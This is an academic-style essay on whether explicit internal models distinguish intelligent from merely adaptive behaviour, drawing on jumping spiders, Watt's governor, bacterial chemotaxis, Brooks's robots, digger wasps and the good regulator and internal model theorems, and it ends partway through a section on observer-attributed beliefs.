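# Explicit and implicit internal representation as a criterion for intelligence in organisms and machines

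## The proposed criterion and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have long looked for something inside a system that would separate intelligent behaviour from behaviour that merely suits the circumstances. One candidate is an internal representation of the world that the system itself can consult. The idea is attractive because it would distinguish an animal that works out a detour from a thermostat.

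An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a circuit and the heating comes on. The room then warms up and the strip straightens. The device has no description of the room and no forecast of what will happen to it.

*Portia* is a jumping spider that eats other spiders and often approaches them by a roundabout route. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a 2020 review, describes an experiment in which a spider began each trial on top of a tower. From there it could see two displays, one with lures made from prey spiders and one with dead leaves of about the same size, and a pathway leading to each. *Portia* avoids water, which surrounded the platform below, so the only dry way to the lures was to climb down and walk directly away from them first. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*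 describes a similar test of fifteen spider-eating species, in which the spiders could not see or smell the prey once they had started down. The great majority still took the right path, and the result was statistically significant in every species.

Something inside the spiders must have stored information about what they saw from the tower until they reached the ground. On the way down they seemed intent on the start of the correct path, so they may have remembered only which post to head for. Even that is more than the thermostat has, because its strip responds to the current temperature, while the spiders acted on something they could no longer sense.

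### The criterion and its terms

Under the proposed criterion, a system's behaviour is intelligent if it comes from explicit representations of the world, which the system's own processes can read, reason with and run forward when the thing represented is absent. Behaviour is adaptive if it suits the circumstances and keeps the system within its required limits, however it comes about. It is *merely* adaptive if it does not come from explicit representations.

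*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives the usual reason for basing a criterion of intelligence on internal organisation. Some well-known definitions rely on performance, such as the ability to achieve goals across many environments or the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. These definitions capture success but do not specify what kind of internal organisation makes it intelligent rather than accidental. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) instead treats any behaviour that leaves a living thing better placed to survive or reproduce as a successful adaptation and therefore as intelligent, with bird migration as the example. This view needs no internal criterion to separate intelligent adaptations from others, but its drawback is that calling an organism's behaviour intelligent adds nothing to calling it adaptive.

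Several words in the criterion also have looser everyday meanings, and much of the disagreement about the criterion comes from switching between the two senses. The least demanding term is *tracking*. An internal state tracks a condition in the environment if it changes reliably with that condition, as the strip's bend changes with the temperature. Tracking does not imply that the system can do anything else with the state.

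*Intelligent Behaviour* (Coelho Mollo, 2022) describes *representations* as states that carry information about external conditions, or stand in for them, and that the system uses for that reason to guide its behaviour. They can also be true or false. If an experimenter swapped the two boxes while the spider was climbing down, the spider would walk to the empty one, and it would be natural to say it was mistaken about where the prey was. The thermostat is a harder case. A candle near the strip will keep the heating off in a freezing room, but it is debatable whether the strip then misrepresents the room or responds correctly to the candle.

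A *state representation* is a representation of how things currently are. A *world model* is an internal structure that maps a given state and action to what follows from them. In chess, a diagram of the position is a state representation, and the rules of movement are a world model because they determine the position each move leads to. *Simulation* is running a world model forward through a sequence of states without acting, as a chess player does when thinking three moves ahead.

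*Offline use* means using a representation while the thing represented is not acting on the senses. Memory is enough for this, without simulation. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* reviews experiments in which octopuses saw a reward behind a barrier, entered an opaque corridor and then chose between two openings, only one of which led to the reward. They chose correctly about three times in four. An octopus could do this by remembering "left" until it had to choose, with no model of what its actions lead to.

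Information is *explicit* in a system if the system's own processes can read it with little or no further computation. A list of expenses with the total at the bottom contains the total explicitly. Without that last line, the list contains the total only implicitly, because a reader has to add up the expenses to get it. Information is also implicit if it shapes behaviour without being in a form that anything in the system reads. In a thermostat, for example, the shape of the metal strip and the position of the contact determine the temperature at which the heating comes on, but no part of the thermostat can look up that temperature and use it for something else. Explicitness is a matter of degree, and there is more than one way to measure it.

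The criterion's distinction between explicit and implicit representation does not depend on consciousness or speech. Psychologists, by contrast, usually call knowledge explicit when a person can bring it to mind and put it into words. People who have seen enough letter strings from an artificial grammar, for example, can often sort new strings correctly without being able to state the rule, and psychologists then credit them with implicit knowledge of it. By that standard, no spider has explicit knowledge. In the criterion's sense, the road map in a car's navigation unit is explicit because the route-finding program reads it directly, even though the unit is not aware of it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly proposes, for artificial networks, that an agent does not have to interpret its model reflectively, as long as there is a stable interface through which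 the model can be used to derive claims about the thing modelled.

### Necessary, sufficient or good evidence

People who link intelligence to explicit representation may be making any of at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence. Here R stands for a system that uses explicit representations to guide its behaviour, and I for a system that behaves intelligently.

The first claim is that R is necessary for I. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) contains a strong version, that no system can act intelligently without a deep model of the world that includes the system itself. One clear case of an intelligent system without explicit representations would refute this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought he could build such systems. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) reproduces his summary of a 1991 paper, whose thesis was that "intelligent behavior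 could be generated without having explicit manipulable internal representations." Brooks accepted that numbers passed between the parts of his robots, but denied that anything in the robots served as a description of the world for the rest of the machine to use. The argument also depends on whether the robots' behavior counts as intelligent.

A separate claim is that explicit representation is sufficient for intelligence. Systems that have good models but do not seem intelligent are a problem for this claim. A car's navigation unit, for example, holds an explicit map, computes routes over it and recomputes them when the driver misses a turn, yet few people would call it intelligent. A defender can reply that the map is too narrow, or that the unit has no purposes of its own for the map to serve. If either reply is right, explicit representation is not enough for intelligence without breadth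 or purpose.

The most modest claim is that R is evidence of I. All this takes is that intelligent systems have explicit representations more often than other systems do:

P(R | I) > P(R | not I)

This follows from either of the stronger claims, setting aside trivial cases. If R is necessary, the left side is 1. If R is sufficient, the right side is 0. It can also hold when both claims are false, because a single counterexample only changes the probabilities. It would fail if R were found everywhere. The philosopher Matthew Sims lists many scholars who hold that any organism, including *E. coli*, that can prepare for conditions it has not yet met must have an internal model. If they are right, and if the bacterium's model counts as explicit, then the two probabilities are close together and finding a model is almost no evidence of intelligence. The necessity claim would still be safe, but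 it would be about as informative as saying that intelligent creatures have a metabolism. The criterion's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what "explicit" means.

### Craik, Dennett and Sterelny

The modern form of the idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who tried to explain in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) how thought can predict events. He divided the process into three steps. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold first translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols, then reasons from these symbols to others, and finally translates the result back, by building to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true. This gives much the same result as putting up the bridge and sending a train over it, but it is cheaper.

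Craik pointed out that machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the sea would at a given port. The predictor shared what Craik called a relation-structure with the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered, though it looked nothing like a tide. He proposed that nervous systems do the same. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. Including the organism's own actions makes this a world model and not just a picture. Craik offered all of this as a hypothesis. He described the physiological evidence as scanty, and he expected any working model to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing modelled.

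The tide predictor has a model and runs it ahead of events, but people carry out the first and third of Craik's steps when they set the machine up and read its answer. The criterion could be sufficient only if it also required the same system to make the prediction and act on it.

Craik remains a starting point for the current debate. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) begin with him in *Agentic Large Language Models* when they ask whether language models have world models, and then distinguish a weak sense of the term from a strong one. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if a researcher can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, causally affect what the network does, and support generalisation to new situations. Only the strong sense is close to Craik's idea, because a decodable state may be just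 a record of how things stand that the network never uses.

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett turned the same thought into an evolutionary ladder, which he admitted was oversimplified. At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, whose genes fix their design in advance and which survive or die depending on that design. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat whatever brings a reward, which works unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, discard the worst options before trying them, so they can reject a bad hypothesis without dying from it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also adopt tools for thinking from their culture, especially words.

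The Popperian creature is the one that resembles the criterion. Dennett argues that to reject an action without trying it, a creature needs an inner filter containing enough information about the outside world to do better than chance. The filter need not be a replica of the world, and the creature need not ask itself questions. In some of his examples it is hard to find a model at all. Infants who have never fallen, for instance, refuse to crawl onto a sheet of glass above a drop because the sight triggers an evolved fear. They reject the action in advance, but may do so without any model they could use for another purpose.

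Dennett also counts a wide range of animals as Popperian creatures, including birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates. Part of his evidence is that rats that had wandered around an empty maze later found a reward in it much faster than rats new to it. Equating intelligence with this level sets a very low threshold and does not yet require explicit representation.

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), as set out in Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), starts with the simplest kind of control, a detection system, which links one cue to one response. When hair cells on a cockroach register a gust of air, for example, the cockroach runs. Such systems need few resources and work well where cues are reliable, but they are easy to exploit. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Selection can then favour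 two kinds of improvement. One is robust tracking, in which an animal combines several cues. Reed warblers, for instance, use an egg's size, colour and time of appearance, among other things, to decide whether a cuckoo laid it. The other is response breadth, in which the same registered fact can lead to different actions. An animal that has spotted a predator might flee, approach or stay alert. Together, these improvements produce what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks some aspect of the world but does "not have the function of controlling particular behaviors."

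Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, agrees that decoupling matters but doubts that response breadth is a good test of it. A vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, prepare to fight or become more watchful. But it may be registering "eagle close by" in one case and "eagle far off" in another, with a single fixed response to each. What looked like one flexible representation would then be several rigid ones. Papineau suggests looking at motivation instead. If seeing a fruit tree leads an animal to sit in its shade when hot and to climb it when hungry, then the representation of the tree is not tied to either behaviour. Frogs seem to fail this test, because they use separate visual information to snap at flies and to steer around obstacles.

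Papineau's test seems better because it does not depend on how finely one describes what the animal perceives. Ward (2026) applies the idea beyond belief-like states, arguing that a state that directs behaviour counts as a representation only if its contribution to an outcome can be separated from any particular behaviour.

Decoupling is the closest idea in this tradition to explicitness, since a state that serves both hunger and heat must be in a form that more than one process can use. But decoupling does not require a world model. An animal could know where a tree is and use that fact for several purposes, yet be unable, unlike Craik's organism, to predict the result of an action it had never tried. The criterion as people usually state it does not distinguish decoupling from having a world model, though the two may well affect behaviour differently.

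### What would count as intelligent behaviour

To test any of this, one needs a way of picking out intelligent behaviour that does not already mention representations. Otherwise the criterion is true by definition, and no spider or robot could ever count against it. Coelho Mollo supplies a usable one. Looking across definitions from several sciences, he finds four features that keep coming up, and he proposes that an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough:

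- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, changing appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, changing appropriately in the light of its past dealings with the world.

Coelho Mollo uses "adaptive" here to mean learning from experience, which is narrower than its sense in the phrase "merely adaptive behaviour". A thermostat is not adaptive in this sense, even if it regulates temperature well, because it does not learn.

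Coelho Mollo presents this as an operational characterisation, a list of symptoms and not a definition. It will have borderline cases, and "often enough" has no exact value. A lucky success does not count, and neither does competence at a single kind of task. Generality and flexibility also come in degrees, and he sets a vague threshold below which they no longer amount to intelligence. Bacteria and plants can qualify if they meet the same standard as everything else. The list is purely behavioural so that it favours no species or mechanism. It leaves open whether representations explain the behaviour, and he thinks they do so only for some forms of intelligence.

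This target already poses a difficulty for the sufficiency claim. Coelho Mollo mentions Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, as systems that choose rationally within one narrow domain without being intelligent. Both represent the board position in a form their own search can use, and both run through possible continuations before they move. They are very clear examples of explicit representation used in simulation, yet neither could do anything except play its game.

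## Feedback control: adapting without a model to consult

Many systems cope with changing conditions but, unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, seem to have no model. Most work by negative feedback, in which a departure from some preferred condition triggers a change that reduces it. The thermostat is a simple example. More instructive ones are the governor of a steam engine, a bacterium looking for food, and the robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s. All of them have internal states that change with the surroundings, but people disagree about whether those states represent anything.

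### Watt's governor

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when a worker connects another one, and the looms already running slow down with it. A person adjusting the steam valve by hand might react too slowly. James Watt solved this problem with the centrifugal governor, which millers already used in windmills. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing out and up. A linkage connects the arms to the valve, so that it lets in less steam when they rise and more when they fall.

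The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists in 1995 as an example of how a mind might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates the change needed, adjusts the valve and starts again. This device would have to pass a figure for the speed from one step to the next. In Watt's governor, the engine, the arms and the valve all move at the same time, so there are no separate steps and no figures to pass between them.

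Van Gelder rejected the obvious reply that the angle of the arms stands for the speed, and Bechtel goes through his reasons in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Correlation alone would not make the angle a representation of the speed, and van Gelder doubted that the two were properly correlated. His main objection was that "standing for" is too simple a relation for two quantities that continuously determine each other.

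The equation for the arms makes the point about correlation clearer:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction. The rotation pushes the arms out, gravity pulls them back, and friction damps the movement. When the engine runs steadily with the arms raised and still, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so each speed has its own angle. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the valve responds to an angle that doesn't yet match the current speed.

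Bechtel replies that this lag is no objection, because anyone who believes in representations expects them to be wrong sometimes, and a late one is slightly wrong. He also says it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation", as long as their explanation identifies a state that some part of the machine uses because of the information it carries. He thinks their explanation of the governor does this. The flywheel's speed can't directly open a valve, so Watt added the arms to put the speed in a form the valve could use. He adds that one thing can represent another while also helping to change it, as the arms do with the speed.

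Bechtel seems to be right, at least for a modest notion of representation. But his reply raises a problem for the proposed criterion of intelligence. If the arm angle represents the speed, it does so explicitly, because the valve linkage responds to it without further computation. Explicitness in this minimal sense therefore cannot distinguish a spider from a steam engine.

The governor uses the angle only to move the valve. No part of the machine can test what would happen at another speed by setting the arms to an angle that the engine is not producing. The preferred speed, like the thermostat's set temperature, is only implicit in the way the parts are arranged. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, describe this as the difference between *being* a model and *having* one. An outside observer can treat the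 governor as a model of its engine, but the governor has no model that it uses to draw inferences. They regard the distinction as a matter of degree, and suggest that having a model may make imagination and thinking about alternatives possible. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to anything that regulates well, though the beliefs may be trivial.

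Even with the governor, the engine's speed depends weakly on its workload, as Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, although textbooks often credit the governor with keeping the speed constant. An extra loom needs more steam, but the valve stays further open only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles a little below its old speed. Weinberger prefers to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to the demand for it.

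Any controller whose correction is proportional to the present error likewise leaves some error when a disturbance persists. If the error fell to zero, the correction would too, and the disturbance would create the error again. Removing the error completely requires a correction that can continue after the error reaches zero.

### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has such a correction, made by small chemical tags on its receptors. The cell swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It cannot aim at food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts towards the source.

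To do this it has to detect whether things are getting better. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (Das and ten Wolde, 2026) notes that larger cells can compare the concentration at their front and back. Bacteria, which are small and fast-moving, compare the present concentration with that of the recent past, which requires some kind of memory.

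The memory is in the receptors. At any moment each receptor complex is either active or inactive, and active ones send a signal that makes the cell tumble. Attractant molecules make receptors less active. Enzymes also add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them again, and the more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more active it tends to be. In a widely used model, the fraction of active receptors, *a*, is

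a = 1/(1 + eᶠ), with f = N(log L − αm)

where L is the concentration of attractant, m is the level of methylation, and N and α are positive constants. The variable f is the difference in free energy between the active and inactive states. Methylation changes at a rate that depends on activity alone:

dm/dt = F(a)

F falls as activity rises, and is zero at one particular activity, a₀.

If the attractant concentration around the cell suddenly doubles and stays there, log L jumps, f rises, activity drops and the cell tumbles less. While activity is below a₀, F is positive, so methyl groups accumulate, lowering f and raising activity until it returns to a₀. Within minutes the cell is tumbling at its usual rate and is ready to respond to the next change, but its methylation is higher than before. At rest, αm equals log L plus a constant, so the methylation level records the concentration the cell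 has adapted to, and f measures how far the present concentration differs from it.

This is an example of what engineers call integral control. Close to a₀ the function F is nearly a straight line, −k(a − a₀), where k is a positive constant. Adding up the changes in methylation since time zero then gives

m(t) = m(0) − k ∫₀ᵗ [a(s) − a₀] ds

The correction is proportional to the accumulated error and not to the present one. A persistent error, however small, keeps adding to the total, so the correction can stop changing only when the error is zero. Combining the equations for a constant concentration shows that the activity does get there:

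da/dt = −kNα a(1 − a)(a − a₀)

The coefficient of (a − a₀) is negative, so activity falls when it is above a₀ and rises when it is below. The methyl groups remain after the error is gone. The governor has nothing comparable, because its valve can stay in a new position only while the speed differs from its set point.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, used this idea to explain the surprising experimental finding that the bacterium still adapts precisely when the amounts of its signalling proteins change dramatically. In the model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had proposed, one enzyme adds methyl groups to all receptors indiscriminately, while another removes them only from active ones. The balance between the two therefore depends on activity, whatever the concentration outside. Changing the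 amount of either enzyme moves the resting activity, but the cell still returns to the new level after a disturbance. Yi and colleagues showed that the structure of this model includes integral control, and argued that any robust system of perfect adaptation needs some form of it. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close might be good enough for real cells.

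The guarantee also holds only while the concentration is constant. If the cell swims up a gradient on which log L rises at a steady rate, methylation has to keep rising too, and it can do so only if activity stays below a₀. This is useful because it keeps tumbling rare while conditions improve. But it also means that the cell's own movement pushes its sensor away from the resting state. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) emphasise this complication in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

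Even an accurate sensor does not guarantee good navigation. In mathematical models of cells, Das and ten Wolde measured the flow of information from the surroundings to the sensor's output, and the flow from that output, through the cell's movement, back to what the cell senses next. Each flow measures how much one signal's past improves predictions of the other, beyond what the other's own past provides. In shallow gradients, the two flows alone determined how well the model cells navigated, and simulated *E. coli* followed the same relation with no fitted parameters. But when the cells responded too strongly, they navigated poorly even though both flows were high. Das and ten Wolde call the sensor's output an "internal representation" of its input, but their use of the term requires only tracking, meaning that the output reliably encodes the input.

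### Is the bacterium estimating something?

*A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering* (Nakamura and Kobayashi, 2020) gives a more demanding description of the same chemistry, based on what an ideal statistician would do in the bacterium's position. The imagined cell moves back and forth along a line, with more attractant in one direction. It reverses at random and measures the concentration with some noise. The ideal method keeps a running estimate of the probability that the cell is heading the wrong way. Each measurement moves the estimate up or down, and between measurements it drifts back towards the average proportion of time that such a cell spends heading the wrong way.

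The equations for this ideal estimate, written in log odds and without the noise, have the same form as the equations for the receptors. Receptor activity corresponds to the probability, and methylation corresponds to the term that pulls the estimate back to its long-run average. The theory also predicts the shape of F, which biologists previously had to infer from experiments. With two adjustable parameters, the predicted curve fits the measured one well, including its gentle slope in the middle and its steep drop near full activity. The fitted long-run average is 0.28, as if the cell expected to be going the wrong way a little over a quarter of the time.

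The network can fairly be called "near-optimal" in form, but less so in its parameter values. The fit implies that the estimate drifts back at a rate of about 0.034 per second, while measurements of tumbling put the ideal rate at roughly 0.3 to 1 per second. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that laboratory liquids may make the cells tumble more than they would in nature, or that N is larger than they assumed. It is also possible that evolution has optimised the network's structure but not every parameter.

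The equivalence shows only that one process fits two descriptions, not that the bacterium has a belief about which way it is going. One could say when such a belief would be false, for instance when random noise raises receptor activity while the cell is heading for food. But the cell contains no estimate beyond the receptor activity itself, and in the model that activity only sets the tumbling rate and adjusts methylation. The assumptions about how often the cell turns are in the rate constants of the chemistry, where nothing can look them up or revise them.

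*Portia* could walk away from its prey in order to reach it, but a bacterium can make such a detour only by luck. When it swims away from food, it tumbles more and so tends to lose its direction. To set out deliberately for a rich patch beyond a poor stretch, it would need some record of the patch that did not depend on whether conditions had improved in the last few moments.

### Brooks's robots

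Brooks tried to get much more varied behaviour out of equally direct connections. Most mobile robots of the time used their sensors to build a description of the room, used the description to plan a route, and then moved. Brooks instead gave each robot several layers of control. Each layer connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby. The layer above it picked a new random direction every few seconds, and another headed for distant places. Higher layers could override signals in lower ones. With only the bottom two running, the robot still wandered without bumping into things.

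A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. After Herbert drove up to a can, its arm started to move when the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped turning, without any message from the wheels' controller. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, so it would also close on a can that a person placed there. The layers coordinated through the robot's body and the objects around it.

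Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough does not need an internal copy. A copy would take time to build and would be wrong as soon as an object moved.

The slogan is stronger than his considered view. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his reply to critics who thought he rejected all representation. He said he had rejected the schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but his robots could still have "representations which are partial models of the world". His robots are therefore evidence that a machine can do without a central description of its surroundings, but weaker evidence that it can do without representations.

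Using the world as a model also works only when the relevant part of the world is there to sense. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this objection to both the robots and the governor, and Facchin reconstructs their argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*.

Even so, these machines and the bacterium do things that people might take as signs of a model. The governor tracks the speed of its engine. *E. coli* remembers the recent past and keeps adapting despite large changes in its own chemistry. Herbert combined many simple behaviours to run an errand. We can explain each of these without a state that is available for anything but the job it was built or selected for. Tracking, memory and robust adaptation are therefore poor evidence on their own that a system has a model it can consult.

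Some biologists would still call the bacterium intelligent. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* lists robust adaptation as an important feature of "intelligence" in microbes, with chemotaxis among its examples. Anyone who agrees has to either give up the claim that intelligence requires explicit representation or count the methyl groups as explicit in the same minimal sense as the governor's arms.

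### The wasp that kept checking

It is much harder to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal works like this. The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal following a mindless routine. It stores paralysed crickets in a burrow as food for its young. In the version that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, the wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times.

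In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the Sphex anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported a wasp that repeated the inspection forty times, but he also described another colony of the same species in which the wasps soon stopped inspecting, some after two or three trials, and pulled the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species, and their wasp also stopped inspecting after a few repetitions. The book from which the story probably reached cognitive science described Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge omitted the Peckhams' result from his 1963 retelling, which Dennett and Hofstadter quoted.

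Later studies found mixed results. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic one in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern by drawing the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may serve a purpose. Brockmann thought it almost certainly helped wasps deal with prey that can get stuck in the burrow, and Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps go inside to turn round so that they can pull the caterpillar in after them.

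The most telling case in Keijzer's history is *Ammophila*, a small wasp that Gerard Baerends studied in the 1930s. He could make it repeat the inspection up to twenty times, which is usually read as a sign of great rigidity, but it also looks after several nests at once and visits each one to check on the larva before bringing more food. Baerends replaced the nests with plaster ones, changed the number of caterpillars inside, and showed that what a wasp found on this visit affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. A more recent study, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, found that digger wasps kept track of up to nine burrows and made errors in only 1.5% of deliveries.

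The same insect can get stuck in a loop at the entrance to a burrow and remember for a day what is inside it. The loop and the memory are evidence about different small steps in her routine. Breaking out of the loop doesn't show that a wasp understands what the inspection is for, since a tendency to inspect that weakened a little with each repetition would have the same effect. Baerends's experiments with plaster nests are better evidence than any number of experiments with moved crickets, because the wasp had to act on the contents of a nest long after she had left it.

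## Whether successful behaviour proves that a model is present

Baerends inferred from a wasp's later behaviour that she had kept a record of what was in her nest. Since 1970 several researchers have tried to generalise this kind of inference by proving that anything that performs a certain task well enough must contain a model. Such a proof would greatly help people who think that intelligence requires explicit representation, because they could show that a brain or computer contains a model without looking inside it. Several proofs now exist, and their mathematics is mostly sound. But they use different definitions of "model", and most do not show that the system contains anything it could consult.

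### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that disturbances push around and a regulator that tries to keep the outcome steady. At an airport, the disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies, the state of the system includes the positions of the aircraft, and the control tower is the regulator. The state s and the tower's action r together determine the outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

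H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing always happens. It does not measure whether the outcome is good, so a control tower that never let any aircraft take off would score perfectly.

Their theorem is that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum chooses its action as a fixed function of the state, r = h(s). Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. If it slightly favoured the action whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the entropy cannot have been minimal. All the actions the regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

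Conant and Ashby treat the function h as the model. But a function can give the same value for every input. If the contents of an insulated crate stay at 5 °C in all weather as long as its heater is off, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the heater off, and this constant policy counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. At the other extreme, the regulator could copy the state to its output. The researcher John Wentworth gives this example in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, and adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, which leaves it nothing to reconstruct.

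The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could do just as well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex. They still concluded that a brain must model its surroundings so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

Conant and Ashby considered feedback on errors a primitive form of regulation, because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. As an example of a better form, they describe a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold and trigger extra heating, so its blood temperature rises without falling first. This is clearly anticipation, but a fixed connection from skin to muscle could produce it, and their theorem would count that connection as a model too.

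The title of the good regulator paper has had more influence than its proof. A 2024 post, *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, puts the paper's citations at over 1,700 and says that what it shows is debated. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects attempts to derive machine consciousness from the theorem, but fully accepts that the theorem makes internal models necessary for regulation. That concedes too much, because a heater that is always off can satisfy the theorem without having an internal model.

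Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must store information about the system. It receives information in two rounds and must choose what to store from the first before it sees the second. The second round determines which of many decision problems it faces. The regulator must store as little as possible while still choosing optimally in all of them. Suppose these problems are varied enough that any difference in what the first round implied about the system would matter in at least one. The regulator must then store exactly the probability of each possible state given the first round, in some encoding.

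The variety of problems is essential. *Portia* on its tower had one problem to solve, so remembering which post to head for was enough. If the spider might also have needed to avoid a rival or choose different prey once on the ground, it would have had to remember more of what it had seen. Even so, Wentworth's theorem guarantees only a state representation, unless the unknown "state" includes the rules for how the system changes. The theorem also requires perfect choices and no wasted memory, conditions that a spider probably doesn't meet.

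### A copy of the disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, is a more substantial result from control engineering. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as the claim that a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them.

Once regulation has succeeded, the error is zero but the disturbance continues, so the controller must keep producing a signal that cancels it. With no error as input, the controller's own dynamics have to generate the right pattern. A constant disturbance d obeys dd/dt = 0. Under integral control, such as the bacterium's, the correction obeys the same equation once the error is zero. A steady swell that rocks a ship obeys d²x/dt² = −ω²x, where ω is its frequency, and a controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency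 to cancel it perfectly.

The model here contributes to the successful behaviour, but it can be very small. An integral controller's entire model of the world is that the disturbance stays constant.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what one version of the principle assumes. The controller can observe the full state of the thing it controls. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there. They find one of the further assumptions difficult to motivate. They define a model as a simplified copy that keeps in step. If μ translates states of the world into states of the copy, and u is the rule by which each changes, then

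μ(u_world(x)) = u_copy(μ(x))

Letting the world change and then translating its state into the model's gives the same result as translating first and then letting the model change. Baltieri and colleagues prove that anything with an internal model in this sense can also be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner, one that revises probabilities as evidence comes in. But its observations don't affect how its estimate changes over time. Kelvin's tide predictor was similar, since it could stay in step with the tide without observing the sea.

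### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, including the many simple robots that seem to manage without a model. They begin with a set of good combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of combinations lies entirely within the good ones and the system never leaves R once it is there. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states y for which the pair (x, y) belongs to R:

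ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The theorem is that these beliefs always change as a rational person's could, given what the agent does and senses.

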